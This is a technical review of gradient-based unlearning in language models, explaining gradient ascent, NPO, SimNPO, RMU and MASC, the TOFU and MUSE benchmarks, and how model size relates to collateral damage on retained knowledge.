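# How model size affects gradient-based unlearning and the damage it does to other knowledge

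## What is gradient-based unlearning, and what does it mean for it to be precise?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects a chosen part of its training data. Gradient-based unlearning does this by adjusting the model's internal numbers in small steps, as training does, except that each step makes the model worse at the chosen material. On language models, the technique takes little compute but usually harms other knowledge. The few published experiments have given conflicting results on whether that harm grows or shrinks as models get larger.

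### Loss, gradient and running training in reverse

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest across thousands of other tokens. Models learn to do this in pre-training, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, describes as training at massive scale on simple tasks such as next-word prediction.

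Training changes the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it uses to compute the probabilities from the input text. A small language model today has about a billion of them. A large share of the weights contributes to the answer about Paris, and no single weight holds that fact. The same weights also contribute to many other answers.

Training uses a score called the loss to determine which way to change the weights. For next-token prediction, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower probability means a higher loss. If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If the model gave it only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6.

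The gradient measures how much the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. Suppose a model has two weights. Raising the first by 0.001 raises the loss by about 0.002, and raising the second by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.001. The gradient is then (2, −1). It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, which here means raising the first weight by twice as much as the second is lowered. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. A real gradient has billions of entries, but the procedure is the same.

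Gradient ascent uses the same training procedure but negates the objective on the passages to be forgotten, so each update makes them less probable. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) used this method in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* and found that a few updates were enough. Later methods add terms to the objective that limit changes to the rest of the model.

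### The retrained model as the standard

Suppose a newspaper demands that a developer remove 500 articles from a model. The articles are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The natural standard of success is the retrained model, which the developer would have got by training from scratch on only the retain set.

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) formally defines unlearning as exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as retrained models, and as approximate if the two distributions are within a chosen distance of each other. The definition compares distributions because the starting weights and the order of the data are random, so two retraining runs never end with exactly the same weights.

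If one of the 500 articles mentions that Paris is the capital of France, the retrained model will still get this right, because many other pages contain the same fact. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correctly unlearned model should still get right whatever the retrained model gets right, and should lose only the extra knowledge that came from the forget set. An update that makes the model fail completely on the forget set has therefore often removed too much.

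Many people who want unlearning, though, want the fact itself gone, wherever the training data mentioned it. Triantafillou and colleagues propose the word "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. Yoon and colleagues propose almost the reverse, with "unlearning" for a precisely specified dataset and terms such as "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. Most papers still use one word for both, and so does the research on model size, in which Jang and colleagues removed passages of training text while other groups removed facts. For a well-known fact, the proper reference is a model that never saw any example of it, but Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to list all those examples.

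### Why developers want unlearning, and why they do not simply retrain

The demand for unlearning comes partly from law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as summarised in *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), lets people request the erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Jang and colleagues cite the chatbot Iruda, which drew a lawsuit in 2021 after it gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. For safety, developers would also like to release models without knowledge that helps someone make biological or chemical weapons or break into computer systems. Jang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training data was easier to extract from larger models.

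Retraining would satisfy most of these requests, but it is expensive. According to the model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page, training Llama 3.1 took 1.46 million GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter version, 7.0 million for the 70-billion version and 30.84 million for the 405-billion version. A single GPU would need about 167 years to train the smallest and 3,500 to train the largest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. The next deletion request would incur the cost of training again. By comparison, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), who worked with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters in *The Silence of the Facts*, needed about an hour and a half on one GPU to run four unlearning methods. The saving grows with model size, so the developers of the largest models have the most to gain from unlearning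 that works.

### Collateral damage and precision

Collateral damage is the loss of performance that unlearning causes on anything outside the forget set. It arises because examples share weights. In a linear model, each example is a list of features, and the prediction is the sum of each feature times its weight. An ascent step on a forgotten example moves the weights along that example's feature list. The prediction for any other example then shifts in proportion to the inner product of the two lists, which measures their overlap. Dolgova and Stich (2026) proved in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* that the expected extra error on a retained example, compared with retraining, grows to a first approximation with the square of this overlap. Halving the overlap therefore cuts the damage to about a quarter, and an example with no overlap is almost unaffected. Dolgova and Stich's experiments used image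 classifiers, and language models are far from linear, so the result is only a guide to what to expect from them.

Dolgova and Stich also count damage as collateral only if retraining without the forget set would not have caused it. If the forget set contained the only text about a minor river, the retrained model would know nothing about the river either, so losing that knowledge would not count as collateral damage.

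Unlearning is more precise when it does less collateral damage for a given amount of forgetting. The amount of forgetting has to be held fixed because a method that barely changes the model does almost no damage but also removes almost nothing. *PreUnlearn* (Su, Shah and Le, 2026) divides the rise in loss on some other text by the rise in loss on the forget set. A ratio near 0 means the removal was selective. A ratio of 1 means loss rose as much on the other text as on the forget set, and a ratio above 1 means it rose more.

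Which other text one picks makes a great difference. Suppose a developer unlearns "Paris is the capital of France" and wants to know what else has gone. Three kinds of question would help:

- Other facts about France, such as its currency. These share the subject of the forgotten fact.
- Other questions with the answer "Paris", such as which city is home to the Louvre.
- Something unrelated, such as 7 times 8.

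Questions of the first two kinds test near knowledge, and the arithmetic tests far knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues built separate test sets for shared subjects and shared answers, which is useful because a model can fail on each for different reasons. A crude update may make the token "Paris" improbable everywhere without changing the model's knowledge of France. The model would then fail the Louvre question but still answer the currency question correctly. The update can also make the answer itself nonsensical. After unlearning, one of their 8-billion-parameter models gave the capital of France as "LaBaguette", whereas a model that had never learned the fact would presumably have guessed a city.

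Su and colleagues ran plain gradient ascent on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using groups of Wikipedia passages as forget sets, and tested the model with multiple-choice questions before and after. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forgotten passages, 3.6 on other passages from the same topic, and 2.9 on passages from different topics. The damage to other knowledge was only slightly smaller on different topics, at roughly 0.3 of a point for each point of intended forgetting, compared with 0.4 on the same topic. This accuracy test covered one model and one method.

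It is not always clear whether losing related knowledge is damage or part of thorough unlearning. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has forgotten that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Someone who knows the tower is in Paris could deduce the forgotten fact from that statement. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) takes the strict view that removing a fact also means removing enough of the facts that imply it, which in its test data can mean more than ten further facts for a single target. A developer with that aim wants the model to lose some related knowledge, but the same losses are damage to a developer who must delete one document and keep everything else.

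Existing methods handle near knowledge poorly. *DUSK* (2026) tested nine recent methods on documents that mix shared facts with unique ones, and they either erased information that should have stayed or failed to forget the target fully. Evaluations have often missed this problem because, as *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) observes, most check only whether the target is gone and whether the model's general abilities survive. A model that had lost half of what it knew about France could still pass both checks.

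### Two opposite expectations about size

There is good reason to expect precise unlearning to be easier in larger models, because their additional weights can store facts more separately. If the fact about Paris and the fact about the Louvre depend on largely different combinations of weights, their gradients overlap less, and a step that unlearns one should hardly disturb the other. Early evidence supported this. Jang and colleagues reported that gradient ascent caused "little to no degradation" of general performance in larger models.

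The opposite argument is that larger models learn facts more firmly, so erasing them could do more damage to other knowledge. Borisiuk and colleagues asked Llama 3 models about well-known facts before any unlearning and scored them by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer, from 0 to 1, that appears in order in the model's reply. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.099, the 3-billion model 0.381 and the 8-billion model 0.536. On obscure facts, even the largest scored only 0.051. If a small model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.3 and a large one gives it 0.99, then reducing both to 0.01 means raising the loss by 3.4 in the small model and by 4.6 in the large one. The larger increase takes more training, which has more opportunity to damage other knowledge. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) similarly suggests that popular facts may be more deeply embedded in a model and so harder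 to erase.

Larger models may also connect each fact to more of the others. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gradient ascent worked better on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters than on two smaller ones, which the paper attributes to larger models better capturing how facts relate. The connections helped there because the goal was to remove a fact along with others that imply it. When related facts are meant to stay, the same connections could spread the damage to them. Borisiuk and colleagues report that popular facts are harder to remove from larger models, which often lose related knowledge in the process.

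Both arguments could be right. A larger model's extra room might protect arithmetic while its tighter connections expose its other knowledge of France to damage. Whether size seemed to help would then depend on whether an experiment tested arithmetic or that other knowledge of France.

A model's "size" usually means its parameter count, which can grow with either width or depth. Width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model, and depth is the number of layers that process the list in turn. The largest Llama 3.1 has a width of 16,384 and 126 layers, according to ApX's model listing. The argument that larger models have more room is mostly about width, since a longer list offers more separate directions in which to store things. Added depth may not have the same effect.

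Our World in Data notes that model size, training data and computing power typically need to grow together, so a larger model has usually also been trained on more text for longer. The three GPT-Neo models that Jang and colleagues compared, with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, were at least trained on the same 825-gigabyte collection. The four models in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3) come from three developers and were trained on different text. The larger two had better results, but their training text could explain this as much as their number of weights.

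## How do gradient ascent and its successors work, and why does plain ascent run out of control?

In ordinary training, the updates shrink as the model improves. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, so its updates grow as the model forgets. Most later methods try to limit this growth.

### One ascent step on one token

Training moves the weights θ to θ − η∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Gradient ascent (GA) moves them to θ + η∇L, with L computed on the forget set.

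The effect on a single prediction follows from the last stage of the model's computation. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. To get probabilities, it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose the correct next token has logit z and probability p, and some other token j has logit z_j and probability p_j. The loss is −log p, and differentiating it gives:

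∂L/∂z = −(1 − p)

∂L/∂z_j = p_j

An ascent step pushes the correct token's logit down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99, this factor is 0.01. At a probability of 0.5 the factor is 0.5, and at 0.01 it is 0.99.

Training uses the same gradient with the opposite sign, so its updates shrink toward zero as p, the probability of the correct token, approaches 1. Ascent starts with small updates on a confident model, and they are nearly at full size once the model has forgotten. With a vocabulary of two tokens, if each step lowers the correct token's logit relative to the other's by 1 − p, then p takes about 105 steps to fall from 0.99 to 0.5 and only six more to fall to 0.01.

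In practice the slow start is less visible because most experiments use an optimiser such as AdamW, which rescales each update by the size of recent gradients. But rescaling does little to correct the imbalance between tokens. When ascent works on many tokens at once, the ones the model has already forgotten contribute more to the update than the ones it still knows.

GA also raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely wrong token gains most, whether or not it makes sense. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that such objectives specify what should become less likely but not what the model should output instead. If a model is trained to forget that Paris is the capital of France, GA's objective doesn't penalize "LaBaguette" any more than other wrong answers.

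### Why the process does not stop

The loss has a minimum of 0 but no maximum, so gradient ascent can always raise it further. The gradient stays close to full strength as the loss rises, so steps taken after the model has forgotten the target text still change weights that other knowledge depends on.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse. They ran gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. TOFU's "model utility" score, which covers retained and general knowledge, quickly dropped to zero, and the model began producing gibberish. Its "forget quality", a statistical comparison with a retrained model, improved briefly and then fell. When the forget set was 1% of the data, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step. A developer could stop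 at that peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best stopping time across cases.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured the damage at each step with the G-effect, the inner product of the gradient of the loss on some chosen data and the gradient of the unlearning objective. A negative value means the step makes the model worse on that data. A good method would have a strongly negative G-effect on the forget set and a near-zero or positive one on retained data.

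When gradient ascent was used to unlearn 5% of TOFU from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000. The G-effect on retained data was similar in size and timing. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, and was greatest in the first 11 layers, which Wang and colleagues associate with general knowledge. Later values were closer to zero only because most of the damage had already happened.

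Wang and colleagues attribute the runaway to a factor of 1/p in the gradient, which grows as the model forgets. The gradient of log p is 1/p times the gradient of p, and with respect to the correct token's logit the gradient of p is p(1 − p), so the product is 1 − p, as in the derivation above. The gradient on the logit therefore stays bounded, but it doesn't shrink as the model forgets.

### Adding retained data

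The simplest repair is to train on retained examples at the same time. Gradient difference, often shortened to GradDiff, minimises

average of log P over the forget set + λ × average of −log P over the retain set,

where P is the probability the model gives to a whole passage or answer and λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term is GA and the second is ordinary training.

Another option is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and replaces the second term with

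λ × average KL divergence between the current and original predictions on the retain set.

The ordinary retain loss trains the model to give the correct token a higher probability. The KL penalty instead discourages changes to the whole distribution, including the probabilities of second and third choices. Wang and colleagues compared the two, each paired with a milder forget loss than GA's, and found that the KL penalty protected retained performance better.

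Either addition helps, but neither bounds the forget loss. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, removed 5% of TOFU from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that started with a utility of 0.62. GA reduced utility to 0.00, while gradient difference left it at 0.56. However, when Wang and colleagues used GA with a KL penalty on the same benchmark, utility still fell to 0 when they removed 5% or 10% of the data. When they removed 1%, it fell only from 0.63 to 0.54.

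Similarity between the forget and retain sets is part of the problem. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ascent Fails to Forget* that ascent methods frequently fail because the two sets are statistically dependent, and that even simple correlations can be enough to cause failure. Retraining gives a forgotten example zero weight in the loss, whereas ascent gives it a negative weight, which can cancel the positive weight of a similar example in the retain set.

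One of their toy problems has four identical data points, two of which must be unlearned. Retraining keeps the other two in the training data. Combining ascent on the first two with descent on the other two makes their gradients cancel exactly, so the model behaves as if all four had been removed. The retrained classifier labels 11 of the 12 remaining points correctly. The combined objective produces a different decision boundary, which labels 10 correctly and misclassifies both retained copies. More training on the retain set may not fix this, because the model can be stuck in a local minimum.

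When the forget set is chosen at random, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on new test data, since it has seen neither. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also prove that the probability of these two accuracies differing by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of forgotten examples. With 1,000 examples, a gap of 5 percentage points or more has a probability of at most about 1.3%. An update that drives accuracy on the forget set to zero therefore moves the model away from the retrained one and must also harm performance on similar new data.

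For logistic regression, a simple type of classifier, they show that for some sizes of forget set the combined objective moves the model in the opposite direction from retraining. Leaving the model alone would then be better than taking even one step. Their experiments used image classifiers, and most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. They did not test language models, and they do not claim that ascent always fails. For language models, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly describes loss-raising methods as most effective when the forget and retain gradients point in clearly different directions.

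### Making the push fade: NPO and SimNPO

Zhang and colleagues changed the forget loss itself. Their method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), comes from a kind of training in which developers show a model pairs of better and worse answers. NPO drops the better answer and treats the text to be forgotten as the worse one. Let r be the current probability of the whole passage divided by its probability under the original model. The NPO loss is

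(2/β) × log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive setting. The loss falls towards 0 as r does and can go no lower. Its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight:

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1, when r = 1, and falls to 0.67 once the passage is half as likely as it was at the start, 0.18 at a tenth as likely and 0.02 at a hundredth. A smaller β makes the weight fall more slowly. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89 at r = 0.1, and as β approaches 0 the method reduces to GA.

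In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression with nearly unrelated forget examples, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of steps under GA but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. When they made a model forget 10% of TOFU, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tested that both reached a meaningful forget quality and kept most of the model's utility.

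In those experiments, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forget quality as well as utility, although forget quality fell again as the weight rose to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the general form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact. A retrained model would also answer in the usual form and get the fact wrong.

NPO weights each example by comparing the current model with the original, which Fan and colleagues consider a weakness. Suppose two answers now both have a probability of 0.05, but the original model gave one of them 0.5 and the other 0.05. With β = 1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.18 and the second a weight of 1. It therefore works less strongly to suppress the answer the original model knew better, which is usually the harder one to remove. The weight is also close to 1 for every example in the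 early steps, when NPO acts much like GA and can do much of its damage.

Length causes another distortion, because r is computed over the whole passage. In a 20-token answer, r drops to about 0.1 when each token's probability falls by only 11%. Fan and colleagues split a TOFU forget set by answer length and found that NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half and 0.58 on the shorter half.

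Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the forget loss and averages over length. Let q be the geometric mean of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, and n the number of tokens. In its basic form, SimNPO minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + q^β),

and its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by

(1/n) × 2q^β / (1 + q^β).

With SimNPO, the push to make tokens less likely fades when they are improbable in absolute terms, however probable they were at the start. On the TOFU task where GA had reduced utility to 0.00, utility was 0.57 with NPO and 0.58 with SimNPO. SimNPO's gain over NPO was mainly in forget quality, which rose from 0.79 to 0.99. Both methods used a retain loss.

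Wang and colleagues tried a more direct way to limit GA, multiplying its loss on each token by p^α, where p is the model's probability for the correct token. With α = 1, the size of the gradient on that token's logit becomes p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 at p = 0.01. When the Llama 2 model was trained to forget 5% of TOFU, weighted GA with a KL penalty left its utility at 0.64, about where it began, whereas unweighted GA with the same penalty reduced it to 0.

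The brake prevented collapse, but the update still damaged retained knowledge more than the utility score reflects. Wang and colleagues also measured extraction strength, which they consider a more direct measure of how much knowledge the weights still hold. It fell from 0.77 to 0.01 on the forget set, as intended, but also from 0.83 to 0.47 on retained data.

The G-effect analysis also suggests that NPO does more than stop early. Its weights tended to be larger for examples whose removal did little harm to retained data, though some examples that would have been safe and useful to unlearn got low weights. Without added retained data, none of the forget losses that Wang and colleagues studied fully avoided harm to other knowledge.

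### Disrupting hidden states: RMU

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) leaves the output probabilities alone and works on hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model. Let h be the hidden state at a chosen layer, h₀ the original model's hidden state for the same text, u a fixed random vector of length 1, and c a number that sets its scale. The loss, as *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives it, is

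average of ‖h − cu‖² over the forget set + α × average of ‖h − h₀‖² over the retain set.

The first term moves the hidden states for forgotten text towards the random vector, which gives later layers little usable information. The second keeps the hidden states for retained text where they were. Unlike GA, the forget term has an end point, because its gradient with respect to h shrinks to zero as h approaches cu.

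The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An early version of the paper chose its target more deliberately, by comparing the hidden states for prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism" and steering the model toward the novice. The loss applied to one layer, and training changed only that layer and the two before it.

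On Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, this version cut accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing would give 25%). Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Much of the damage was to closely related knowledge, as the model kept most of its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that GA also brought WMDP accuracy close to guessing, but substantially reduced MMLU accuracy on both models tested.

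RMU needs careful tuning. Wang and colleagues applied it at layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama 2, and layer 22 worked best. In their analysis, RMU's gains in forgetting came with similar losses in general performance, as with GA. A poorly chosen c could even work against unlearning. The right c also depends on the length of the hidden-state vectors, which varies between models. To account for this, *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive variant that scales the target to the length of the original hidden state.

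### Margin self-correction, and the methods side by side

Developers cannot tell from any of these losses when to stop training. They usually run a fixed number of steps, save several versions of the model, test them all and choose one. Di Gennaro and colleagues designed margin self-correction (MASC) to stop by itself.

At each position in a forgotten passage, MASC compares the original next token with the k most likely alternatives. It computes the original token's share of the probability within that group and treats the token as suppressed once the share is at or below a threshold ρ. The loss works on logits and has a constant slope for any token above the threshold, so it pushes strongly even when the token's probability is close to 1, where gradient ascent is weakest. The push stops completely once the token is slightly below the threshold. MASC also applies a KL penalty on retained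 data.

During training, MASC monitors between 8 and 16 of the forgotten passages and stops when the share of token positions with a probability above the threshold ρ falls to a chosen level. This limits the probability that the model reproduces a passage verbatim. If at least 18 of the tokens in a 20-token passage are at or below ρ = 0.5, the probability of the whole passage is at most 0.5¹⁸, or about 4 in a million. This limit does not apply to paraphrases.

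Di Gennaro and colleagues compared MASC with the earlier methods on 7-billion-parameter models. They used TOFU, with 10% of the data to be forgotten, and MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and Harry Potter books. The TOFU forgetting score in the table is 1 minus ROUGE-L, so a higher number means less of the original answer remains. The MUSE columns give scores on questions about the forgotten and retained texts.

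| Method | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: utility | News: forgotten text | News: retained text | Books: forgotten text | Books: retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.024 | 0.628 | 66.5 | 54.9 | 47.1 | 69.1 |
| Retrained model | 0.601 | 0.613 | 32.6 | 55.3 | 30.3 | 68.7 |
| GA | 0.330 | 0.459 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.598 | 0.561 | 25.3 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 41.2 |
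| NPO | 0.366 | 0.533 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.362 | 0.516 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 67.7 |
| RMU | 0.080 | 0.618 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 22.4 | 60.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.349 | 0.596 | 45.8 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 47.8 |
| MASC | 0.629 | 0.666 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 30.9 | 65.3 |

On both MUSE tasks, plain GA and plain NPO wiped out the knowledge meant to be retained along with the knowledge meant to be forgotten. NPO usually collapses more slowly than GA, but it avoided collapse on these tasks only when a KL penalty was added. Much of NPO's good reputation therefore seems to depend on the retained data that developers usually add to it.

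GA kept a utility of 0.459 on TOFU, whereas Fan and colleagues reported 0.00 even though their forget set was half as large. This is probably because the GA run here ended sooner. Its forgetting score was 0.330, so the model could still reproduce about two thirds of the original answers, as measured by ROUGE-L. RMU's utility on TOFU was high for a similar reason, since the model had forgotten almost nothing.

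MASC did best on TOFU in both columns and took 88 seconds, compared with 307 for GA and 907 for gradient difference. Its utility was higher than before unlearning, so the score must reflect something besides preserved knowledge. In Fan and colleagues' results, for example, one component of the utility score, based on the probability of correct answers about real authors, rose from 0.44 to 0.59 after gradient difference, while the ROUGE-L score on the same questions fell from 0.93 to 0.59. MASC trained only small add-on modules called LoRA adapters and left the original weights frozen, so the table can't be used to tell how much of its advantage comes from the new loss.

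The ranking of methods by damage to retained knowledge depends on the text being forgotten. For each point lost on the forgotten news articles, gradient difference lost about 0.5 of a point on the retained ones, compared with about 0.7 for RMU, MASC and NPO with a KL penalty, and 0.9 for SimNPO. On the books, NPO with a KL penalty lost only 0.06 of a point for each point of forgetting, compared with 0.24 for MASC and 0.59 for gradient difference. These ratios come from runs that stopped at very different degrees of forgetting. For example, NPO with a KL penalty preserved the most knowledge of the retained news articles, but it also left in place more than three quarters of the knowledge it was meant to remove.

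## How is collateral damage measured, and how can models of different sizes be compared fairly?

Researchers measure collateral damage either by asking an unlearned model questions and scoring its answers, or by checking how well it still predicts ordinary text. Benchmarks combine such tests with a fixed forget set so that different groups can run the same task. Much of the published evidence comes from two benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, which were designed to compare unlearning methods. Comparing models of different sizes on them takes care, because a larger model usually starts with higher scores, which can therefore fall further.

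### TOFU

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. These authors were not in any model's pre-training data, so the researcher first fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 questions and then tries to make it unlearn those about 2, 10 or 20 authors. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, serves as the retrained model. With real training data, that comparison would require a full training run.

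TOFU tests for damage at three distances from the forget set, with questions about the other invented authors, about real authors and about the world in general. Each set yields three scores. Two are the probability of the correct answer and ROUGE-L recall. The third comes from the truth ratio, in which all probabilities are adjusted for length:

R = average probability of several wrong answers / probability of the right answer in new words

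R is the average probability of the wrong answers divided by the probability of the right one, so if R is 0.2, the wrong answers are on average a fifth as likely as the right one. The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence the model saw. For an invented author of historical fiction, a wrong answer might use the same sentence but change the genre to romance. On retained questions, the score is 1 − R, or 0 if R is above 1.

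"Model utility" is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting numbers, so a single low number can pull it down sharply. If eight are 0.8 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.72 but the harmonic mean is 0.45. A model that scored 0.45 on all nine would have the same utility. A reader can't tell from model utility whether the damage is near the forget set or far from it.

To measure "forget quality", the researcher computes the truth ratio of every forgotten question with both the unlearned model and the retrained one. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

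A p-value depends on the number of questions as well as the gap. A gap of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.4 with the 40 questions in TOFU's 1% task, but less than one in a million with the 400 questions in its 10% task. Forget quality is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has forgotten, and its values can't be compared across forget sets of different sizes.

Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (7 billion). When they removed 1% of the data, utility looked stable but forget quality never rose above 0.01. On larger forget sets, the models that reached high forget quality had become unusable. Damage was also greater on knowledge more similar to the forgotten data. As Llama 2 unlearned 5% of the data with gradient difference, ROUGE-L fell sharply on the other invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world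 facts. TOFU is still widely used, and the 2026 paper *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* reports results for the same two models.

However, the knowledge that TOFU removes is unusual because the model learns it in five passes just before unlearning, and Ren and colleagues note that it has little entanglement with real data. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) points out that TOFU does not test "hard-retain" knowledge, which is closely tied to the target but should stay. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) found that small, harmless changes to several popular benchmarks revealed far more damage to retained information than the original versions had. One change puts a question about forgotten information and a question about retained information in the same prompt, and the unlearned model then fails to answer either.

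### MUSE

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, replaced invented question sets with real text. One forget set consists of BBC news articles and the other of the Harry Potter books. The retained text is other news in the first case and a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia in the second. MUSE has six criteria:

- **Verbatim memory:** the model should not continue a forgotten passage word for word.
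- **Knowledge memory:** it should not answer questions about the forgotten text.
- **Privacy:** nobody should be able to tell that the text was in the training data.
- **Utility:** the model should still answer questions about the retained text.
- **Scalability:** utility should hold up as the forget set grows.
- **Sustainability:** utility should hold up under one request after another.

The privacy test uses the model's loss. After good unlearning, the loss on forgotten articles should be similar to the loss on articles the model was not trained on, so an abnormally high loss on the forgotten articles reveals that the model was trained on them, just as an abnormally low one does.

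In 2024, Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters and reported that unlearning reduced utility by 24.2% to 100% relative to the retrained model. But their results also include losses below this range, such as 17.4% for NPO with a KL penalty on the news articles. One method increased utility by 1.5%, but it didn't make the model forget anything.

They also enlarged the news forget set from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. For gradient ascent, NPO and their variants, utility fell as the set grew. When they split the 3.3 million tokens into four successive requests, utility also tended to fall with each request. At a fixed batch size, a forget set four times as large takes about four times as many updates per pass, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of more text from that of more training.

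Later evaluations found that the damage depends heavily on the settings. Lee and colleagues ran NPO with a KL penalty on the Harry Potter books and got a score of 25.0 on the forgotten text, while the score on retained text fell from 66.9 to 44.6. Di Gennaro and colleagues ran the same method in 2026 and reached similar forgetting, but the retained score fell by only 1.4 points. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that gradient ascent with a retain term, which many papers had dismissed as weak, performed well once the weight of that term was tuned.

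### What general benchmarks overlook

To check for distant damage, researchers often run a broad test such as MMLU before and after unlearning. These tests are well known and take little compute, but they cover a fixed set of topics and mostly use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer without writing a coherent sentence.

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for damage that such tests miss. They first took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write harmless questions around them. If a forgotten text explained how to mix chemicals for a bomb, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find other harmless questions that the unlearned model answered badly. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an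 incomplete or unintelligible answer.

| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Keyword questions graded 1 | Searched questions graded 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with random answers and a retain loss | 0.535 | 0.512 | 38.5% | 89.4% |
| Gradient ascent with KL penalty | 0.535 | 0.516 | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.535 | 0.536 | 31.7% | 82.3% |
| RMU | 0.585 | 0.574 | 45.7% | 98.7% |

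Before unlearning, none of the keyword answers and at most 1% of the others received the lowest grade. The figures for searched questions show that serious gaps exist but not how common they are in ordinary use, because Ko and colleagues kept only questions on which the unlearned model had already failed during the search. The keyword questions are better evidence of frequency, since Ko and colleagues wrote them without reference to any unlearned model. After unlearning, between a third and three quarters of the keyword answers were useless, while MMLU scores changed by no more than 2.3 points.

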